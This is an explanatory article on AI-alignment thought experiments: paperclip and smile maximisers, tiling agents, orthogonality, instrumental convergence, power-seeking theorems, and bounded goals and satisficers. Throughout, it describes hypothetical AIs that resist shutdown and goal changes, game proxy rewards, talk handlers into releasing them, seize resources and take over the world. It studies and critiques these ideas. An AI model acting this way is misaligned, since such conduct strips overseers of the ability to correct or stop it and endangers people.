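# Paperclip maximisers, smile maximisers and tiling agents: thought experiments about AI with the wrong goal

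## The ideas the thought experiments rest on

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Similar thought experiments also involve a very capable agent with one simple goal that leaves out what people value, such as producing smiles, calculating more digits of pi, or getting an exact count of the grains of sand on an island.

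The agent in these stories is usually a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community can do what no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either because it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect. The rest of the vocabulary comes partly from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and partly from machine learning.

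### Utility and maximisers

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers and larger gaps for stronger preferences. Decision theorists today typically use "utility" to mean only preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though Bentham and Mill used it for pleasure or happiness. So a paperclip maximiser need not enjoy paperclips, or feel anything at all.

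The "by how much" starts to matter when the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to. It then needs the expected utility of each action: the utility of every possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is if the agent takes the action, and added up. In symbols, for an action A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o).

Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. The safe plan has a 90% chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips, and the long shot has a 10% chance of yielding 20,000. A plan that fails yields none.

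| | Expected utility if utility = number of paperclips | Expected utility if utility = square root of that number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe plan | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.9 × 31.6 = 28.5 |
| Long shot | 0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000 | 0.1 × 141.4 = 14.1 |

An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips takes the long shot, even though that leaves it with nothing nine times out of ten, while an agent whose utility is the square root of that number takes the safe plan. Both agents always prefer more paperclips to fewer, so they rank the outcomes identically. They choose differently because each extra paperclip adds a different amount of utility for each agent. The scale of the numbers doesn't affect an agent's choices, so doubling every utility or adding seven to each would change none of them.

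Philosophers disagree about how to read "given A" in the formula when somebody has already predicted what the agent will do. The disagreement rarely matters for an agent choosing on its own, but it matters a good deal when two agents can predict each other.

A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. In the standard definition of the paperclip version, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. That utility is linear, like the middle column of the table: the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, so more paperclips are always better. The agent only has to prefer, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so it does not have to be all-knowing.

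A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility passes a set threshold. If utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 800, a satisficer would accept either plan in the table, and its definition does not determine which one it chooses.

### Goals, means and proxies

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, seeks steel wire only to make paperclips, so it will switch to another material if it finds one that makes more of them. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent routinely changes its instrumental goals as it learns more, but has reason to protect its final goals from change.

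An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling an urge to. Bostrom illustrates this with tax returns. Most people file them, and filing averts trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say humans have a drive to fill out tax forms. A superintelligence could likewise seek power only because it is useful for its other goals. Kindness can also be instrumental, and an agent that helps people only as a means has no reason to continue once helping stops being useful.

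A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to specify, such as smiles for happiness. Engineers use proxies routinely. To reduce a classifier's mistakes, for example, they commonly train it on a different quantity that is easier to compute with. This is usually harmless because improving the proxy also improves the true objective, but a system may find a way to improve the proxy alone. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the problem of AI alignment as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, and adds that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps.

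### The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence

Two claims carry most of the weight in these thought experiments, and both have their usual statement in Bostrom's 2012 paper.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a brilliant paperclip maximiser would be reasonable in some richer sense. The thesis concerns which agents are possible in principle, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

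Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The claim applies to a wide range of goals and situations but not all of them, and it doesn't predict the particular steps an agent would take to get these things.

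Philosophers have argued over both, and the case of the paperclip maximiser is where those arguments belong.

### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers intended. Researchers distinguish two ways this can happen, using terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019).

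Outer misalignment means that the goal the designers specify or reward is not the one they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) retells an example in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, so it saw no dry tomatoes, scored well and stopped watering. The training worked as designed, but the reward was mistaken because it depended on what the agent could see.

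Inner misalignment means that training leaves the system with a goal other than the one it was trained on. The standard example is a video game called CoinRun, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used as a test. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

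The coin case differs because the reward was not at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the agent received the reward if and only if it got the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same score on every training level, so the score did not distinguish between them. Varying the coin's position more during training made the failure rarer, which fits that explanation. The two failures can also occur together, when a designer specifies a poor goal and the system learns yet another one.

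Many current writers, including those of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call these failures goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. The newer terms do not match the older ones exactly, because Hubinger and colleagues reserved "inner alignment" for trained systems that themselves search through possible plans and score them against an objective represented inside the system. A system can produce good results without doing this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimising. By this strict standard, it is unclear whether the CoinRun agent has an objective, since watching it run to the right does not reveal how it decides to. Most people now use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any case in which a system learns to pursue the wrong thing, and the looser sense is enough for the thought experiments.

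### Two meanings of "tiling"

The word "tiling" turns up in this literature with two unrelated meanings, and Yudkowsky has used both.

Tiling of matter means filling all available space with copies of whatever scores highest per unit of matter. Suppose a goal awards one point per smile, and the agent counts a face-shaped arrangement of a few molecules as a smile. A living human uses far more matter per point than that arrangement does, so the agent does best by finding the smallest thing that counts and making it everywhere. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) describes an AI that "ends up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces". A universe packed with paperclips is tiled in the same sense.

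A tiling agent is an agent whose way of deciding leads it to approve successors that share its goal and its way of deciding. The successor may be a new machine or the same machine after it has rewritten its own code. The agent's design repeats from one version to the next, and Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, compares the versions to identical tiles on a plane. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, uses "tile" for agents that approve the construction of successors similar to themselves. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* applies the word to properties instead of whole agents. There, a set of properties tiles if its presence in both an agent and its successor guarantees that no self-modification will change it.

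In this second sense, a tiling agent passes its goal on to its successors, whether it wants paperclips or wants people to flourish. It is therefore not necessarily misaligned. Demski pursues tiling as a route to safety, arguing that if an AI would remove its own safety constraints given the chance, its makers are effectively fighting it.

An agent can fit either meaning without fitting the other. An agent devoted to human flourishing could pass its design on through a thousand generations of successors without making the galaxy any less varied. An agent that wanted to cover the galaxy in paperclips might not be a tiling agent if it had no way to confirm that a smarter successor would keep the same goal. The formal theory of tiling agents developed around this problem.

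### What a story about paperclips is for

Paperclips are in the thought experiment because they are a dull and unlikely goal. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion took place, explains that a paperclip machine is very unlikely to be built, and that paperclips carry little emotional load or apparent danger, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the story were about an AI built to win wars, a reader could blame the disaster on militarism. With paperclips there is no hatred or ambition to blame, so if the disaster still follows, its cause is great ability combined with a goal that leaves people out.

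The thought experiments isolate the assumption that an AI has the wrong goal by exaggerating it. Actual misalignment can be slight. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* defines misalignment broadly enough to include a system that cares only a little too much about whether people drink green tea, and it is far from obvious that anyone should fear such a system. The thought experiments instead give an agent a goal that contains nothing people value and unlimited ability to pursue it.

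The result is a conditional claim that certain things would happen if an agent like this existed. A critic can object that the outcome does not follow from the set-up, for instance because a maximiser would do better by trading with humans than by fighting them. Or a critic can accept the reasoning but deny that real AI systems will be anything like the agent in the story. Careful argument may settle the first objection, but settling the second requires evidence about how people build and train AI.

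The first four cases are the paperclip maximiser, an agent told to stop at a million paperclips, the smile maximiser, and agents that design their own successors. The remaining cases are a one-off deal between humans and a maximiser, a meeting of two maximisers with different goals, and whether a maximiser would leave any humans alive.

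## The paperclip maximiser

### Where the idea came from

The earliest known mention of a paperclip maximiser is in a message that Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote that he would find hostile AIs less disturbing if he expected them to have any qualities of mind besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

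Bostrom presented his paper that summer at a conference on systems research in Baden-Baden, held from 28 July to 2 August, and it was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's message is more than four months older, but authors usually write conference papers months before they present them, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. Bostrom cites two works by Yudkowsky on other points and credits nobody with the paperclip example. Yudkowsky believes that he described the idea in a still earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody has publicly produced one. The two men knew each other's work, so one may have picked up the example from the other in conversation, but each may also have thought of it alone.

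Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a similar machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. In the version that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) retells from a standard AI textbook, the machine might rationally turn the planet, and everyone on it, into computing resources. This is in one way more surprising than the paperclip example, because a theorem, unlike a paperclip, has nothing to do with the physical world. But the computers that search for a proof are physical, and more of them can search faster.

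### Two readings of the story

Bostrom first uses paperclips to show that an artificial mind could have a completely arbitrary goal. He then describes how a machine could get such a goal by accident, when programmers with good intentions make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". The machine pursues the goal they gave it, a failure now called outer misalignment.

Yudkowsky describes the thought experiment differently. In December 2018 he explained that he had meant a complete failure of alignment, after which a superintelligence has a utility function that looks random to humans. The things that score highest per gram under this function happen to be tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. LessWrong's page on the thought experiment treats this as inner misalignment, because the humans gave the AI some other goal and its internal processes settled on one that seems arbitrary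 to them. The page now calls the agent a "squiggle maximizer" so that readers don't picture an office-supplies factory.

The surviving record from 2003 fits Bostrom's reading better. Yudkowsky's March message mentions neither molecules nor a loss of control over the goal, and his explanation came fifteen years later. He may still be right about what he meant, since a fuller early message could have been lost. The two readings call for different ways of preventing the disaster. If the problem is a badly designed goal, the remedy is a better goal, and Bostrom proposes that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. On Yudkowsky's reading, even a perfect description of friendliness would not help, because the developers don't know how to make the machine adopt the goal they describe.

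### From the goal to the end of the world

Both stories end with the same agent. The argument first assumes that such a machine exists, because the orthogonality thesis claims only that one is possible. While its abilities are roughly human, it might do nothing alarming. It might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or set up a factory.

A paperclip maximiser has reason to acquire resources as long as more matter and energy can always become more paperclips, and acquiring them gains more paperclips than it loses. An agent that values every future paperclip equally can be very patient. If gathering resources stopped production for ten years and then multiplied it by a thousand, the agent would make up the loss in less than four days. An agent whose goal can be satisfied with a few spools of wire has much less reason to keep acquiring resources, which is why critics often ask about limited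 goals.

The machine also has reason to avoid being shut down if its picture of the world includes itself and it expects fewer paperclips if people switch it off. It need not value its own survival, and it should let itself be replaced if its replacement would make more paperclips. Similarly, it would resist attempts to change its goal, since an agent that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. However, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

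The thought experiment next assumes that the agent improves its own intelligence. The agent values intelligence only as a means, so being smarter must let it make enough extra paperclips to justify the effort. For what LessWrong calls an intelligence explosion, the improvements must also build on each other, with each smarter version better at making the next. LessWrong also describes a scenario without an explosion, in which society has already handed most of its work to machines and an AI of only moderate general ability might take over the rest with some narrow trick.

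This is dangerous only if the agent can overcome the people who would try to stop it. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. He expects it to develop advanced technology quickly, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. Even on an isolated computer with only a text connection, it might persuade its handlers to let it out. This forecast would be wrong if several AIs of similar ability were watching one another, or if AI improved slowly enough for people to react.

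The last step, in which the agent takes the Earth apart, assumes that it expects this to yield more paperclips than leaving people alone or working with them. In Yudkowsky's words, people are to such an agent "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom wrote in a 2012 paper that there may be situations in which such an agent does best by promoting human welfare and behaving as its makers intended. But it would behave this way only while doing so led to more paperclips, so good conduct by a weak maximiser is little evidence of how a strong one would behave.

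### Could a superintelligence want something so pointless?

However clever the maximiser is, it has no reason to decide that paperclips aren't worth it, because it gives up nothing it cares about to make them. Many people's first reaction is that a machine clever enough to do all this would see that it was pointless. LessWrong grants that the behaviour looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, and that it would be stupid for a human, because humans also want life, love and variety, which the maximiser does not.

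The argument for orthogonality is easiest to see in a planning program. Such a program needs a model that predicts what each plan would lead to, a way of searching through plans, and a rule for scoring the results. If an engineer replaces a rule that counts paperclips with one that counts healthy children, the model and the search can stay the same. Better prediction and faster search make the program more capable with either rule, and neither favours one rule over the other. Some philosophers would also cite David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, knowledge alone could not produce a new final goal. Bostrom holds that the thesis can draw on Hume's view but does not depend on it.

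Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way the case for existential risk uses this thesis. They reduce that case to two premises:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises, but think "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have, only more of it. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal that someone else has fixed. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

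Suppose the argument uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, including on moral grounds, so Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that far exceeds ours could not. Even a person who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to wonder about that goal.

The intelligence might instead be instrumental. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their games, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account that electricity, computers and people all affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem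 is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that can widen the frame this far again seems generally intelligent, and they see no reason why it would not also examine its own goal.

They illustrate this with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The risk argument works only if this system can have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". Yet it must apparently be unable to think, for example, that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing a human because stabbing hurts. The line between the thoughts it can and cannot have seems arbitrary to them.

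The best reply is that the machine can have every thought on both lists, at least as a thought about what humans believe, and still act as before. It can know that stabbing hurts people, but it follows that it should avoid stabbing only if it cares about the pain. It can also ask whether winning at Go is a good goal, but it needs some standard to answer, and if its only standard is winning at Go, the answer will be yes. Bostrom had already made a version of this argument in 2003. An agent that wants X will generally reject a plan to stop wanting X, because it judges the plan by how much X would result. He added that this need not apply to humans, who have many competing drives and may have no top goal. So the fact that humans revise their goals does not show that a maximiser would.

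Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this. They consider an AI with moral insight but no motivation to act on it, and answer that anyone who relies on such an AI must argue that it is possible. Several traditions in ethics, including Kant's, deny that it is, because they hold that truly knowing what is right already provides a motive to do it. The dispute therefore depends on an old question, whether an agent can know what is right and have no motive to do it. The paperclip story assumes that it can. Müller and Cannon still accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

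*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a more modest complaint, that people who use the thesis treat hostile goals as likely just because they are possible. It accepts Bostrom's point that an artificial mind need not be loyal to a group, resent free-riders or care about its reputation, as a member of an intelligent social species might, and agrees that this answers anyone who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally. The complaint is correct. Almost any goal may be possible for a superintelligence, but developers do not choose goals at random, and the probability of a bad one depends on how they train the system.

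### A theorem about staying switched on

The other main claim, instrumental convergence, is about what agents with many different goals would do. Turner and colleagues proved a version of part of it. They use Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. In this model, the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed and ask what is optimal for most reward functions.

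In a small world of this kind, the agent has two first moves. Going left leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Going right leads to a hub, from which it can go to any of three end states, A, B and C, and stay there for good. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the state it ends up in matters, and it should head for the one with the highest reward.

Now suppose that nobody knows the rewards, and that those of the four end states, including shutdown, are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state then has a one in four chance of being the best. The agent should go left only if shutdown is the best, so going right is optimal three times in four. With 99 end states beyond the hub, it would be optimal 99 times in 100. Going right is usually optimal because most of the end states are there, not because the set-up penalises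 being off.

The proof does not need random rewards. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest number lands on shutdown in 6 of them and beyond the hub in the other 18. More generally, Turner and colleagues show that if one set of long-run destinations contains a copy of another, at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the larger set. A set contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. An agent that has been shut down can't go anywhere else, so in worlds with enough other places to end up, a patient optimal agent avoids shutdown for most reward functions.

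They also define a state's power as its average value to the agent across many possible goals, excluding the reward for starting there. If rewards in the small world are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only shutdown's own reward, which averages 1/2. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards. (This equals the probability above because a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 has probability x of falling below any number x in that range.) So in this world the move that is usually optimal also gains power.

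Pac-Man is a larger example. If the rules of movement stay the same, most possible reward functions still make it best for a patient player not to run straight into a ghost, because dying leads only to a single "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most of these reward functions are unrelated to the game's real score.

The theorem supports the paperclip argument's step about shutdown, and it answers the charge that such worries merely project human instincts onto machines. But the result requires a patient agent. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare shutdown with the hub itself, and under the same random rewards it would be equally likely to prefer either. The theorem also covers only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states that the agent can observe fully, whereas real tasks are messier and trained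 systems are rarely optimal. Nor does it prove that agents gather resources at other agents' expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture this, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others.

The word "most" in the theorem refers to a count that gives equal weight to every way of dealing out the rewards, but designers choose rewards for a purpose, and those rewards need not be typical. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they add that it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids the problem.

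Later work removed the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The key condition is that the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more outcomes can be reached by gaining power, more settings lead the decision-maker to seek it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, argues that trained systems would tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. Theorems of this kind cannot establish whether training produces systems that optimise their reward function.

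### What random desires would lead to

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) uses ordinary decision theory to test Bostrom's whole list and finds that most of it fails. Gallow first separates two claims that people often confuse: that resources, technology and so on would be useful to an agent that had them, and that pursuing them would be rational for the agent. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him, and would probably fail. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second claim, because the argument predicts what an AI will do.

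Some goals don't lead to the items on the list. Sia, Gallow's superintelligence, might want only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources first would make that person wait longer. But Bostrom never claimed that every goal leads to the same means, so Gallow asks whether some actions are more likely than others if we know nothing about Sia's desires and treat them as a random draw from all possible desires.

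Sia's desires here amount to a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete way the world could turn out. Gallow assumes that the number has the same expected value for every outcome, that it is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount, and that knowing how much Sia likes some outcomes gives no information about how much she likes the rest. If Sia has only two actions to choose from, these assumptions make her equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are, even if one is to seize a power station and the other is to do nothing.

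When Sia has three or more actions to choose from, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with an uncertain outcome is an average over many things she may like or dislike, so it is usually middling. An action with one sure outcome gets that outcome's full value, which is more often extreme, so the action is more often the best option and also more often the worst. Gallow further assumes that these values follow a bell curve, and measures how little an action leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This is 1 for a sure thing, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for an even chance among four. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, Sia picks them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

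Gallow finds that Sia has two other biases. One is towards keeping her current desires, which agrees with Bostrom, and the other is towards choices that leave her more choices later. The hub in the small world above is an example of the second. If Sia can plan the whole route, one plan goes left and three go right, and each is equally likely to be the best.

So Gallow and Turner's group do not contradict each other on this point, but Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in any ordinary sense. A long menu takes time to read, and having more options than others can provoke resentment. In a reply to readers of the paper, Gallow adds that the biases have opposing effects on power-seeking. More plans begin by gaining power, which makes power-seeking more likely, but those plans tend to be less predictable, which makes it less likely, and he does not know which effect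 is stronger. Greater intelligence has a similar drawback, because Sia can't be sure what she would choose once she was smarter. Even survival may leave more to chance than death, if Sia is a very new and disruptive kind of agent.

These results weaken the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, but they depend heavily on what "random" means. Gallow treats Sia's opinion of each outcome as independent of her opinion of every other. Familiar goals lack this independence. If an agent likes a world with a billion paperclips, it will also like one with a billion and one, and it will like one with three billion even more. For an agent with such desires, resources can be useful in the same way again and again. Gallow assumes that desires are drawn at random for the sake of argument, and says he doubts it. He thinks it reasonable to expect that training an AI for a task would make it more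 likely to want to perform that task.

The results also allow for a high risk of catastrophe. Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random and she has n options, she chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With four options, this is at least one in eight. If one of the four would destroy humanity and she is able to carry it out, that probability is disastrously high by any normal standard, even if she has no bias towards destruction. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that better evidence has to come from empirical work.

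### How much is more than enough?

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines one premise of the argument, that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have. A natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline against which to compare the likelihood.

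One proposal is to compare the action with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will certainly get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing is obviously how Artie promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. After finding faults in two other baselines, Sharadin concludes that promotion is always a comparison between one action and another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if

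P(success given A) > P(success given B).

The premise about resources then has more than one version. In one, the agent acquires extreme resources rather than none, which promotes almost any goal. But this is worrying only if the agent has to choose between everything and nothing, and people could prevent that by giving every agent easy access to a moderate amount. Sharadin suggests a basic income for AIs, though only to make the point. In another version, the agent acquires extreme resources rather than moderate ones. Having a reason to do that would be dangerous, but many goals provide no such reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

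Sharadin invents a man called Brett to show how sliding between the two versions can mislead. Whatever Brett wants, he will probably be more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. It does not follow that anyone should be afraid of Brett, because he can presumably eat other things.

The objection works against the claim about "almost any goal", but it is much weaker against the paperclip maximiser, for which a moderate amount of steel is never enough. That agent compares expected numbers of paperclips, which rise with the amount of material, rather than probabilities of reaching a target, since it has no target. Sharadin discusses a second account of promotion that suits open-ended goals better. On this account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely, so counting 99% of the sand on a beach is better than counting half. He argues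 that the general argument fails on this account too, but a paperclip maximiser would still prefer the extra steel.

A defender of the general argument therefore needs a reason to think that many of the goals a superintelligence might really have are open-ended in this way. Sharadin considers this reply and answers that nobody has given such a reason. He also points out that the reply abandons the original promise of deriving the danger without assuming anything about the goal. The agent with a small, definite target is the obvious test, because the gum example would lose much of its force if even that agent had reason to gather resources without limit.

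Another way to resist the conclusion is to accept that AIs would want power but deny that they would want it enough to kill for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this view and compare AIs with nation-states. States seek power but do not necessarily wipe out their competitors, partly because they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI with many goals, including a mild concern for humans, might hold back for the same reason. The paperclip maximiser has no such concern, so only the costs and risks of fighting could restrain it.

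These drawbacks shrink as the agent gets stronger, and so do some of the theoretical difficulties. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but expects it to be of limited use for prediction, because it is not always possible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A fortune and a high office, for instance, are useful for different things. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Complete control over the world includes whatever the fortune and the office could provide, so there is less need to know the agent's goal to rank it first.

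## The agent told to make only a million paperclips

A paperclip maximiser can always use more steel because its goal has no upper limit. The obvious fix is to add a limit. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a factory AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips, instead of as many as possible. He argues that it might carry on after making its million, and that asking for exactly one million would not help.

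### Why it might not stop

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. The expected utility of an action is its probability of success, and a sensible agent never puts that probability at exactly 1. It may have miscounted, some of the clips may be faulty, or it may have hallucinated them all. If the order was for at least a million, the agent can make more clips to raise the probability. If the order was for exactly a million, extra clips would spoil the result, so the agent recounts, inspects each clip again, and perhaps builds more computers to work out what it could have missed.

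Recounting adds no paperclips, but it lets the agent correct any mistake it finds. Suppose the agent starts with a one-in-a-million chance of having failed, and each recount would fix 999 out of every 1,000 remaining mistakes.

| | Chance of failure | Expected utility if recounting is free | Expected utility if each recount costs 10⁻⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop now | 10⁻⁶ | 0.999999 | 0.999999 |
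| Recount once | 10⁻⁹ | 0.999999999 | 0.999999989 |
| Recount twice | 10⁻¹² | 0.999999999999 | 0.999999979999 |

The first recount gains the agent less than a millionth of a unit of utility, and the second gains a thousand times less. If recounting doesn't itself reduce utility, the agent still prefers each recount to stopping, because it has no other use for its time or steel. If each recount reduces utility by even a hundred-millionth of a unit, the agent recounts once and stops. People stop rechecking that the front door is locked for much the same reason. The argument therefore depends on the agent caring about nothing except the target.

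Soares uses a different example in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares gives the broom a utility of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Mickey's own utility function would also include, for instance, −10 for a flooded workshop. The broom could gain at most 0.001 from more water, so with that term added, it would stop if more water raised the chance of a flood by more than one in ten thousand.

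An agent that recounted paperclips forever in its own warehouse would harm nobody, but the danger is that it would seize the planet to recount them better. A limited goal gives it less reason to take risks to do this. An agent with an unlimited goal may risk a great deal for an astronomical number of paperclips. Once the million-clip agent has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, no further action can gain it more than a billionth of what it wants. It should not start a war that has a two-in-a-billion chance of ending with its paperclips destroyed, if they must survive to count. However, Bostrom is discussing an agent so far ahead of everyone else that it can take complete control, and for such an agent the risk might be even smaller. The agent also has more to gain before it has made its paperclips. If there is then a 1% chance that people will switch it off, preventing that is worth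 up to 1% of everything it wants.

Other ways of limiting the goal have a similar problem. Bostrom considers a target of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, but the agent can't be certain of hitting that range either. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book, suggests short time horizons, which make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether it succeeded. But until midnight it has reason to use whatever it can get in time, and afterwards it may not be certain that its clock is right.

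### An agent that accepts "good enough"

Limiting an agent's goal doesn't stop it from being a maximiser. A satisficer, by contrast, accepts any plan that passes a threshold. In Bostrom's example, the AI stops looking as soon as it finds a plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Building one factory would pass, but so would the plan with the highest possible chance of success, which might use up the galaxy. If the AI thinks of that plan first, it has no reason to look for another.

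*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post from 2011, gives a reason why a satisficer might choose such a plan. It compares the expected utility of having a maximiser on the job with that of having a satisficer:

E(U, given a maximiser of U) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer of U).

This holds because the maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (The post makes an exception for cases in which other agents punish maximisers.) So if a satisficer has a plan that passes its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser would pass too. If the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own code, rewriting itself is easier than carrying out the plan. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) with the example of a very lazy person who can build genies, and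 who might save the most effort by building ones that are not lazy.

The argument proves only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. Carrying out the original plan also meets the threshold, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't favour either option. Readers of the 2011 post pointed out that the agent needs a further rule to choose between acceptable options, and its behaviour depends on that rule. If it takes the plan with the shortest description, it could well build a maximiser. If it takes the plan that uses the least energy, it is much more likely to build one small factory. The post concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. That conclusion is too strong without some premise about how satisficers search for plans, but a designer still can't rely on the threshold alone to stop a satisficer from building a maximiser.

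Choosing at random among the acceptable plans is no safeguard either. If most of those plans begin by gathering resources, the agent will usually gather resources. The results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also cover agents that choose this way.

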